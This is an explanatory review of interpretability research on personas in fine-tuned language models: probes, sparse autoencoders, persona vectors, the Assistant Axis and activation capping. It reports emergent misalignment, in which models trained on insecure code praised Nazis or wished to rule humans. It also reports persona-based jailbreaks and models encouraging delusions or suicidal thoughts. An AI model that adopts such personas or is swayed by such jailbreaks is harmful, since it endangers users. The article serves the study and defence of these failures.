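# What sparse autoencoders and probes reveal about personas in fine-tuned language models

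## Personas, fine-tuning and the tools that read activations

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, a sampling step picks one, and the cycle repeats. Documents contain many different speakers, so a model that continues text well can write in many voices, from a patient tutor to the villain of a novel. A persona is a consistent character, or set of traits, that a model expresses in its text.

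Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, usually to fit it to a particular task or profession. Since 2025, experiments have shown that it can also change which persona answers the user, sometimes in ways that nobody running the training intended. Researchers can look for such a change by reading the model's answers, or by searching its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, for something that corresponds to a persona. Most of the work on activations uses sparse autoencoders and linear probes, along with a technique that pushes the activations in a chosen direction to see what the model then writes.

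### One network, many speakers

Developers first pre-train a language model on a large body of text (books, news articles, code, forum threads), adjusting its parameters to predict what comes next. The result is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's assistants. In a short story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and David writes a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story, a model plausibly needs some representation of what Linda knows and what David wants. It plausibly needs similar representations of people to continue a speech by Barack Obama or predict the next post in a forum quarrel.

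A base model has no default speaker, but it can act as a crude assistant if it is given a transcript between a human and an assistant and fills in the assistant's lines. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. In post-training, developers train the model on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards, until the assistant's lines are helpful and harmless without the sample conversations. The resulting character is the Assistant persona, and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the post-trained model as adept at predicting what this character might say. The model can still play other characters, such as a pirate, on request. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues holds that post-training selects among characters the model has already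 learned, but how far this is true is disputed.

Fine-tuning a finished assistant uses the same training method again. Each update raises the probability of the answers in the new dataset without specifying a persona. Any change in persona is a by-product, and the training log doesn't record it.

### Tokens, layers and directions

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, examined, the list holds 4,096 numbers and there are 94 layers. The appendix of *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out what a layer does. An attention component reads the streams of the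 current token and of all the tokens before it, and adds its result to the current stream. A second component, a small network known as an MLP, then reads the current stream alone and adds a result of its own. In short:

h after the layer = h + attention(h and earlier tokens) + MLP(h after attention)

Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of what the earlier components contributed. This is why most persona studies read activations from the stream.

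Because an activation is a sum of contributions, a model could store a property of the text by adding a fixed vector whenever the property is present, and more of that vector when the property is stronger. In the usual form of this idea, given in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each concept j has a direction w_j, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of those directions, with most of the weights zero. One direction might represent "French", another "legal language", and a third "the speaker is being sarcastic". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this linear representation hypothesis among the field's core hypotheses, though it remains unproven. A direction need not line up with any one of the activation's 4,096 numbers. Single units in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, so a persona,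 if it has a simple location at all, more likely corresponds to a direction that combines many of those numbers.

### Reading a property chosen in advance

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that reads a property off the activations. To build one for sarcasm, a researcher collects sarcastic and plain texts, labels them, runs the model on each, and records the activations at some layer. Fitting then yields a list of weights w, one per number in the activation, and the probe's score is the dot product: multiply each activation number by its weight and add up the results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which credits linear probes to Alain and Bengio in 2016, averages the score over all n tokens of a text:

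score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

There are several ways to choose w. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the scores separate the labelled examples as well as they can, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that it therefore uses every training activation. Another method takes less compute because it needs no optimisation. It subtracts the mean activation over the examples without the property from the mean over the examples with it, and uses the difference as the direction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds its probes this way from 5,000 examples per class. Its stated reason is that such directions have more causal influence on a model's output than those from logistic regression.

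In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the difference of means to character traits and introduced the persona vector, which is the difference between a model's mean activations when it expresses a trait and when it does not. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the method as using system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to create the contrast. One set of prompts makes the model evil and the other makes it kind.

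All of these methods depend on the labels. If every sarcastic example also happens to be short, a probe can score well by detecting brevity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has one heading on the need for carefully chosen data and another stating that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Both points matter for personas, since a character has a vocabulary, a tone and favourite subjects as well as values.

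### Finding properties that nobody specified

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without labels. It is a second, much simpler network, and its training task is to rebuild the language model's activations from a small number of ingredients. The version that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe as common has an encoder and a decoder of one layer each:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

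x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation and x̂ is the attempted copy. The encoder turns x into a much longer list z, whose entries are the latents. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative entries to zero. The decoder has one direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds the results to form the copy. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂. An older variant drops TopK and adds to the error a penalty on the total size of z, which also drives most entries to zero.

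Without the sparsity constraint, a long z could copy x perfectly in endless uninformative ways. When only a few entries can be nonzero at a time, the easiest way to make a good copy is often to learn a dictionary of directions that each stand for something recurrent in the data. Sparsity suits text because a single sentence touches only a few of the many topics in a corpus. Early SAEs on a small language model produced latents for "Arabic text" and for citations in scientific papers. Dictionaries have since grown, and the smallest one used in *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) has more than 60,000 latents.

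The latents in a sparse autoencoder are unlabeled after training. To interpret one, a researcher finds the texts on which its value is highest and works out what they have in common. Because there are tens of thousands of latents, researchers usually give a language model some high-scoring and some low-scoring texts and ask what concept the high-scoring texts share. They then have a model mark new texts for the presence of that concept and measure how well the marks agree with the latent's values. The label is a hypothesis about the latent, and one such as "villain" may describe only part of what activates it.

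A probe requires labels for a property the researcher has chosen, while an SAE produces candidate properties that the researcher must then interpret. Sharkey and colleagues make the same distinction between choosing a role and looking for the components that fill it, and starting with components and working out their roles. A researcher who suspects that fine-tuning has made a model sarcastic can build a sarcasm probe, but one who has no idea what the training changed needs a list of candidates. Peng and colleagues base their case for SAEs on that kind of search, while granting that simpler methods often beat SAEs at detecting a concept named beforehand.

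### Projection and steering

A direction, wherever it came from, has two uses. Projection measures how far an activation lies along it, again by dot product. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, or subtracts it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu write the operation as

h ← h + αd

where d is the direction and α the strength. The model's parameters stay as they were. The later layers simply receive an altered vector and compute the next token from that.

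Three numbers instead of 4,096 are enough to show both. Suppose the mean activation is (3, 1, 2) when a model plays some persona and (1, 1, 0) when it answers as the Assistant. The persona direction is the difference:

(3, 1, 2) − (1, 1, 0) = (2, 0, 2)

The two means agree on the middle number, so the direction ignores it. Now take a new activation, (2, 1, 0). Its dot product with the direction is 2×2 + 1×0 + 0×2 = 4. On the same scale the Assistant mean scores 2 and the persona mean scores 10, which puts the new activation a quarter of the way from one to the other. A classifier with its threshold at the midpoint, 6, would assign it to the Assistant. (Many papers first divide the direction by its length, here √8 or about 2.83. The score of 4 then becomes 1.41, and the order of the three scores does not change.)

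Steering towards the persona with α = 0.5 adds (1, 0, 1) to the activation. The result is (3, 1, 1), and the score rises from 4 to 8, past the threshold. With α = 1, the activation becomes (4, 1, 2) and scores 12, which is above the persona's average. Subtracting a quarter of the direction steers away from the persona and gives (1.5, 1, −0.5), which scores 2. The Assistant's average score is also 2, but its mean activation is (1, 1, 0). Projection reduces an activation to a single number, so two activations with the same score can differ in every direction perpendicular to this one.

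In a real model, the strength of the added vector has to be chosen carefully. Lu and colleagues add their vector at a middle layer, at every token, and scale it to the typical length of the activations there. If the vector is too weak, it has no visible effect. If it is too strong, it moves the activations to values that ordinary text never produces, and the output becomes incoherent. Studies therefore also report coherence, a judge model's rating of whether an answer makes sense. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) notes that adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument". At strengths sufficient to change the behaviour, some answers were garbled or stopped abruptly.

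### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users did not ask for a flaw, and the answers did not warn of one. Li and colleagues reproduce an example in which a user asks for a function that fetches alerts from a web address. The answer checks that the address belongs to mycompany.com, but the dot before the company's name in the pattern is unescaped, so it matches any character. An attacker could register evil-mycompany.com, and that address would pass the check.

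The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for. Some answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a wish to rule over humans. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. The usual measure is the misalignment rate, the share of sampled answers that a judge model grades as harmful in intent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate was 20% on a set of eight questions and 6% on a wider set of 48 fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues had picked the eight after the fact because the answers were interesting, so the lower figure is the better guide to how often the model misbehaved. The eight questions nonetheless became the standard test, so many later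 rates come from questions selected to show the effect.

The insecure code dataset had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers word for word but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because its answers were identical to those in the insecure code dataset, so insecure code alone could not have caused the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that a flaw the user didn't ask for implies malice in whoever wrote the code, and that the legitimate request gave the flaw an innocent explanation.

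In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset and again found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they wrapped each question in a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, the rate rose to an average of 7.1% over seven training runs. Models trained on sound code stayed near zero with or without the note, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching dataset reached only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, at least, the dataset's innocent framing seems to have confined the bad behaviour to prompts that resemble the training data rather than prevented it.

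To test how general the effect is, Costa and Vicente repeated the comparison in four model families, with 30 answers to each of the eight questions. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning better aligned.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
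| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The control in the middle column is necessary because harmless code alone lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points. Without that control, readers would have attributed the whole 32-point drop to the insecure examples.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested a larger set of models and found the effect less consistently. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, Qwen3-235B and the still larger DeepSeek-V3.1, showed it in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, as do the two Qwen models in the table, so the studies do not really conflict. They imply that insecure code only weakly induces the effect in the smaller open models whose internals most outside researchers can afford to study. Many of those researchers have switched to datasets of bad medical, financial or sports advice, which produce the effect more readily.

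Rates from different studies are hard to compare because the question sets, thresholds and judges vary. Li and colleagues checked GPT-5.4 as a judge against human ratings of 200 answers and found a rank correlation of 0.60. That is adequate for comparing conditions within one study but a poor basis for ranking models across several.

Researchers studying persona features took up this experiment because of a mismatch that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. People would naturally describe the training task as "write insecure code" and the outcome as "be generally evil". The first description doesn't predict the second, so it must leave out something about what the training did to the model. A persona would explain the mismatch, since one character could plausibly both slip flaws into code and recommend a bank robbery. The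 experiment also provides what a test needs: a model from before the training, one from after it, and control models that were trained on nearly the same data and stayed well behaved. Wang and colleagues found SAE latents in GPT-4o that they interpret as misaligned personas. Li and colleagues reject the persona account. In their data, how close a question is to the training examples in the original model's activations predicts how evil the answer will be after training.

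### Three questions to keep apart

The claim that fine-tuning gave a model an evil persona, and that someone has found it in the activations, needs separate evidence on three points: that the persona is readable in the activations, that the reading changes with fine-tuning, and that whatever the direction picks out causes the behaviour. Each of the first two can be true when the next is false.

Readability is the easiest to establish. A probe or persona vector has to separate the persona from others on texts that weren't used to build it, preferably with different subjects and wording. We learn little about fine-tuning from this test, because a base model that can write a convincing villain presumably represents villainy already. In the toy example, the direction (2, 0, 2) gives sensible scores whether or not the model is fine-tuned.

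Finding what fine-tuning changed requires comparing two models, a practice known as model diffing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts, average each latent's activation in each model, and subtract one average from the other. Doing the same for a model trained on harmless data shows how much of the difference any fine-tuning would produce. If the activations are read over the answers, and the fine-tuned model has just written something vicious, they will reflect the vicious words as well as whatever led to them. Reading at the last token of the prompt, before an answer exists, avoids this, as does running both models over identical text. The prompts matter too, given what Dubiński and colleagues found, because a persona that appears only when the question resembles the training data will not show up in readings taken on ordinary questions.

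Even a clear shift in activations may be a side effect of fine-tuning rather than the cause of the bad behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call activation shifts alone "only correlational", and they screen their latents by steering in both directions. Pushing the original model along the direction should induce the bad behaviour, and pushing the fine-tuned model back should repair it. Inducing misbehaviour shows that the direction can produce it, but that could also be true of many directions that the training didn't change. Repair is more relevant because it acts on the model whose behaviour needs explaining, provided that the steered answers remain coherent and the model hasn't simply lost the ability to answer. Neither test shows that the training worked through that direction. Testing that requires keeping activations along the direction fixed during fine-tuning and checking whether the misalignment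 still appears.

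## Persona directions found by prompting a model into different roles

The simplest way to look for a persona in a model's activations is to prompt the model to behave in two different ways and compare the activations, without changing its parameters. Chen and colleagues made this a standard procedure with their persona vectors. Later studies have reused it with small changes, both for single traits, such as evil or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and for whole characters.

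### How to extract a persona vector

The procedure starts with a plain description of the trait. A language model uses it to write pairs of opposed system prompts, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used five pairs per trait. For the trait "consistent", one prompt told the model to favour traditional and established methods, and its partner told it to favour novel ones. The same language model that wrote the prompts also wrote forty questions that could bring out the trait, half for building the vector and half for testing it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses "evil" as its running example. A typical question for that trait asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet containing a lot of cash, and an evil answer is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet.

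The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. A judge model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well it expresses the intended persona and one for coherence, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues keep only the answers that pass a threshold on both. The filter is necessary because the model may not follow the system prompt. For example, a chat model asked to be evil may refuse, and activations from refusals would shift the "evil" average towards the Assistant.

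For each remaining answer, the researcher records the residual stream at one layer for every token of the answer and averages over the tokens. Averaging again over all the answers of one kind gives a single mean, and the persona vector is the difference between the two means:

v = (mean over answers that express the trait) − (mean over answers that do not)

Each layer yields its own vector, and some work better than others. Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight chat model, with ten trait vectors at five layers and had a judge score how strongly the answers expressed each trait. The average score was 71.4 at layer 20 and between 50 and 57 at layers 5, 10, 15 and 25.

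Vectors also differ in length, as do the activations of different models, so the same multiple of v can be a nudge in one model and a shove in another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues correct for this when they steer:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction, and μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer in the model being steered. In any model, a strength of c = 0.1 therefore adds a vector one tenth as long as a typical activation at that layer.

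The format of the prompts affects what a persona vector represents. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied base models, and their main finding was that persona vectors form very early in pre-training. Base models haven't learned to obey system prompts, so they described a malicious character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. They also tried a scripted dialogue and a narrated story. Vectors from all three formats made the model's text more evil, by 10 to 13 points on average from a baseline of 1.6, and each worked on text in the other two formats. But the formats brought out different aspects of evil. A persona vector is an average over the examples someone chose to elicit, so different examples would give a somewhat different vector.

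### Mapping 275 roles

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues extended the method from traits to characters. With Claude Sonnet 4's help, they listed 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. Asking every question under each prompt gave 1,200 answers per role. For comparison, they collected 1,200 answers from the default Assistant, either with no system prompt or with one that told the model to respond as itself. They did this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all open-weight models.

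A judge model sorted the answers into three groups: those in which the tested model fully played the role and never mentioned being an AI, those in which it showed some of the role's attributes but still identified as an AI, and those in which it ignored or refused the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the third group. For each role, they averaged the activations separately for each remaining group with at least ten answers, so the robot role, for instance, could yield both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector. This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

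Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find how the roles differ. This method subtracts the average of all the vectors and finds the direction along which the remainders vary most, which is the first component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance among the roles, even though several hundred vectors with thousands of entries each could have differed in hundreds of unrelated ways. They call the space that these components span "persona space".

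Part of this simplicity comes from averaging over answers to the same questions, which largely cancels out the subject matter. The components of persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations across 18,777 answers to ordinary chat messages, where the subjects vary.

The first component has fantastical characters (bard, ghost, leviathan) at one end and office roles (evaluator, reviewer, consultant) at the other. Different models' activations have no common coordinates, so Lu and colleagues compared the models by measuring how closely each role aligned with the first component in each one and correlating the results. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Later components agree less across models. The second components in Qwen and Llama run from collective beings such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager and correlate at 0.89, but Gemma's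 second component correlates with theirs at less than 0.61. Gemma's third component is almost unrelated to the other two models' third components.

Lu and colleagues computed the components from the roles alone, then located the default Assistant on them. The Assistant was 3% of the range away from the most extreme role on the first component, but at least 27% away from either edge on each of the next nine. The main way roles differ therefore seems to be how much they resemble the Assistant.

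The first component may partly reflect whether the text mentions being an AI, because the analysis combined the "fully" vectors with the "somewhat" vectors, which by definition come from answers in which the model still calls itself an AI. This is unlikely to explain the whole component, because a second run with 240 traits instead of roles gave a first component with *conscientious*, *methodical* and *calm* at one end and *flippant*, *mercurial* and *bitter* at the other.

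### The Assistant Axis and its causal tests

For the rest of their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a difference of means, which they named the Assistant Axis:

Assistant Axis = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of all "fully" role vectors)

A high projection on the axis means that the model's activations resemble those of the default Assistant, while a low projection means that they resemble the average of the other characters. The axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of each model. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors regardless of their lengths, from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction.) The axis and the first component worked equally well for steering. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means for other models because a model's first component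 might have nothing to do with the Assistant.

The first causal test measured how readily a model adopts an assigned role as its own identity. Lu and colleagues used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which unsteered models usually play while still saying that they are language models. When steered away from the Assistant and asked questions like "What is your name?", all three models adopted new identities more often. Qwen tended to describe a human life. As an economist, it said it was born in São Paulo, and as a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, with over a decade of experience. Gemma's new identities tended to be nonhuman, and Llama's were evenly split between human and nonhuman. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose whatever the assigned role.

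The next test used persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. In 1,100 cases across 44 categories of harm, the unsteered models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when asked the same questions without the character. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the harmful share. The models rarely refused outright and more often redirected the question to something harmless. Steering away from the Assistant raised the harmful share only slightly, because these jailbreaks already succeeded most of the time.

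Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, with the axes from their post-trained versions. Base models have no Assistant persona to strengthen, so they gave the models openings such as "My job is to" and classified the continuations. Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists, consultants and other supportive professions, and fewer speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose. When the opening asked for a self-description, the speakers more often called themselves friendly or kind. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly builds on helpful human characters from pre-training, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

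### Drift in conversation

A model can also move along the axis when nobody has asked it to play a role. To measure this, Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) act as users and talk to each of the three models under study, which had no system prompt. Each conversation ran for up to 15 turns, and there were 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talks about emotional problems, and philosophical discussions about AI.

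The projection fell slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the Assistant's range. It fell much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, for all three models and with all three simulated users. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift.

A model's position on the axis seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on gradual drift over many turns. In a regression using numerical summaries of the meaning of 15,000 user messages per model, the latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Projections onto the axis were high after requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit. They were low after emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests for writing in a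 particular voice. When a model drifts steadily during a conversation, the reason may therefore be that the user's messages are becoming steadily more personal.

Later turns in a conversation can also reverse the effect. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its projection started far from the Assistant. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, the projection rose back into the normal range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the samples.

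The reassuring result for coding comes from conversations of 15 turns and may not hold in much longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding-agent sessions, reports persona drift across 23 models from 10 organisations, though its strength varied widely. The drift was mostly in the models' register and how they spoke about themselves. Condensing the earlier context did not reliably remove it, but a single reminder of the intended persona largely did. *ContextEcho* uses a judge to score the text, whereas Lu and colleagues read activations, so the two may not be measuring the same kind of drift.

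To test whether drift matters for safety, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with 440 different harmful questions. The further the first answer lay from the Assistant, the more often the model gave harmful answers in the second turn. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Openings near the Assistant very rarely led to harmful answers. Further away, the character made a large difference. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon produced more harmful answers. The axis measures distance from the Assistant and gives little information about which other persona has replaced it.

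### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant would alter every answer, including the many that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore designed an intervention, activation capping, that acts only when the projection falls below a chosen value τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation h onto it. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and h stays the same. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ, so the "cap" is a lower limit on the projection.

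With three numbers in place of thousands, let v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and τ = 3. An activation of (4, 2, 3) has the projection 0.6×4 + 0×2 + 0.8×3 = 4.8, which is above the floor, so it stays as it is. An activation of (1, 2, 0.5) has the projection 0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = 1, which is 2 too low. Capping adds 2v and gives

(1, 2, 0.5) + (1.2, 0, 1.6) = (2.2, 2, 2.1)

The new projection is 0.6×2.2 + 0.8×2.1 = 3. The middle number, which the axis ignores, is still 2.

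Capping one layer had little effect, so Lu and colleagues capped 8 neighbouring layers of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to late part of each network. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their collection of role-played and default answers. With these settings, the rate of harmful answers to the persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its summary for general readers. Given how often the jailbreaks originally succeeded, even the larger reduction would leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working.

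Lu and colleagues used four benchmarks to check whether capping harmed other abilities: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8k for school mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that keeping a model in its professional persona might weaken its soft skills. Performance held up on all four, and some settings improved it slightly.

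Both results probably make capping look slightly better than it is, because Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and chose the best by its scores on these same jailbreaks and benchmarks. They then checked the chosen setting on a handful of long conversations. In one, an uncapped Qwen encouraged a simulated user's growing delusions about having awakened an AI, and in another, an uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. When they replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged, and Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The benchmarks also leave out fiction and requested role-play, which are legitimate uses at the capped end of the axis. Qwen would still take on a role under capping, but the benchmarks don't measure how well it played the role.

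### What else the contrast picks up

A difference of means contains everything that differs between the two sets of answers. In the Assistant Axis, the model gave the default answers with a neutral prompt or no prompt, and the other answers with an instruction to play a role. Part of the axis could therefore reflect that the model is following a role instruction, whatever the role. Two results count against this as a full explanation. In the drift results, the projection fell during therapy-like conversations that contained no role instruction. Steering also changed the text of base models, which have had no training in following instructions.

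Style is harder to rule out. A model writes differently as a bard or a ghost than as a consultant, and Lu and colleagues average the activations over the answer itself, so their measurements also reflect wording. In one check, they fed answers written by the post-trained Gemma to its base version, repeated the analysis on the base model's activations, and found nearly identical components. They reasonably infer that persona space already exists before post-training. But the base model was only reading those answers, so persona space must also contain a good deal of information that any model reading the text would represent. A drop in the projection during a conversation about grief may therefore partly reflect the answer's warm, personal style.

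Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used sparse autoencoders to look more closely at the mixture in Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model. The model answered emotional messages as the Assistant, answered them as one of four personas (a janitor in a CD store, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story. They recorded which latents were active at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I". Then they discarded latents that appeared too rarely or equally often in every setting. At the turn boundary, they also discarded those that stopped activating when they reworded the instruction, for example from "You are" to "Respond as". Finally, they steered the model with each remaining latent and kept those with a consistent effect. At the middle layer, this left 225 of 31,357 latents.

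Steering with 48 of those 225 made the text more formal, childlike or gritty in tone. Another 35 made it more vivid and literary, and 24 introduced a theme such as animals or heavy machinery. Only five made the model behave more like the Assistant. If this holds for larger models, a vector that separates roles from the Assistant will consist largely of tone and subject matter, even after a check for the exact wording of the prompt.

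Danilov and colleagues also found that, at the middle layer, 44 latents were prominent in both the Assistant and the role-played personas, but only 7 in both the Assistant and the stories. They conclude that a role-played persona keeps a core of the Assistant and adds to it, while a character in a story lacks that core. Taking the difference between the Assistant and its roles cancels out whatever they share. The Assistant Axis therefore makes them look like opposite ends of a scale, even though, in this model at least, the role-played personas are partly built out of the Assistant.

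Some latents in Danilov and colleagues' study separate detached answers from immersed ones, in which the model speaks from inside a role or story. When the user expressed strong emotion in the default setting, these latents sometimes became active and the model turned theatrical, immediately in Gemma and over several turns in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers regard this as a counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis. The match is only suggestive, because the answers were just 50 tokens long and the labels rest on a judge's reading of steered text.

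Steering cannot settle what the axis consists of, because it adds every component of the axis at once. When Lu and colleagues steer a model towards the Assistant and it stops giving harmful answers, the result shows that something in the axis affects harmful behaviour, but it could be the Assistant's values, its sober register or its habit of mentioning that it is an AI.

### Can traits be added together?

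Feng and colleagues make a much stronger claim about persona vectors in *PERSONA* (ICLR 2026). They describe personality traits as approximately orthogonal directions that researchers can scale, add and subtract. When directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, moving along one causes no movement along the others. If they are right, a persona is a sum of independent traits, and a developer could build one from a small library of them.

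They extracted ten vectors, one for each pole of the "Big Five" dimensions from personality psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Scaling the vectors worked well for most traits. With the "careless" vector at strength 1, a judge's score for carelessness rose from 2.8 to 83.8 out of 100. The "self-interested" vector was less effective, reaching only 20.8 at strength 2, and "dependable" had little room to increase because the model scored 93.5 without steering. Adding vectors also worked in the pairs they report. Steering with "outgoing" plus "compassionate" raised both traits, and varying the strength of "compassionate" while holding "outgoing" fixed changed extraversion by at most 1.2 points.

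On PersonalityBench, a set of situational questions, the vectors scored 9.60 out of 10 and fine-tuning scored 9.61, a similarity that Feng and colleagues emphasise. But simply prompting the model with a detailed description of the trait scored 9.43, so the benchmark barely distinguishes between good methods.

Feng and colleagues' measurements don't fit well with their description of the trait vectors as "approximately orthogonal". The cosine similarity between "calm" and "dependable" is 0.751, an angle of about 41 degrees. "Outgoing" and "careless" have a similarity of 0.635, and "nervous" and "careless" 0.601. Feng and colleagues attribute these overlaps to stereotypes in the training text and argue that they do no harm because the side effects are small and predictable. Steering with "nervous" at strength 2 raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. When they added "inventive"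 and "nervous" at strength 1, carelessness came to 11.2, exactly the sum of the 2.8 baseline and the 0.7 and 7.7 points the vectors had added separately. This is good evidence that the effects add up in this case, but the traits aren't independent if steering with one reliably raises another.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested addition more systematically by steering Qwen3-8B with all 171 possible pairs of 19 traits. They classed a trait as a default if the model expressed it strongly without steering and steering added little, and as steerable if it was weak at first and steering amplified it. They compared each trait's score in the pair with its score when steered alone. They counted both traits as surviving if each scored at least 50 and lost no more than 20 points, and both as weakened if each lost more than 20.

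| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Both survive | One dominates | Both weaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two defaults | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One default, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All pairs | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 |

In the bottom row, addition works in 37% of cases, but that rate is inflated because it includes default traits, which the model shows even without their vectors. The fair test is the row with two steerable traits, where both survived in 35 of 120 pairs (29%).

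A difference in steering strength could explain much of the conflict between the two studies. In their controlled tests of addition, Feng and colleagues kept one vector at strength 1 and raised the other no higher than 2, while Zeng and colleagues applied both at 2.5, the maximum they used. Adding two vectors at that strength may have garbled the output regardless of which traits they represented. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not steer with random vectors of the same length, which would have shown whether this was the cause.

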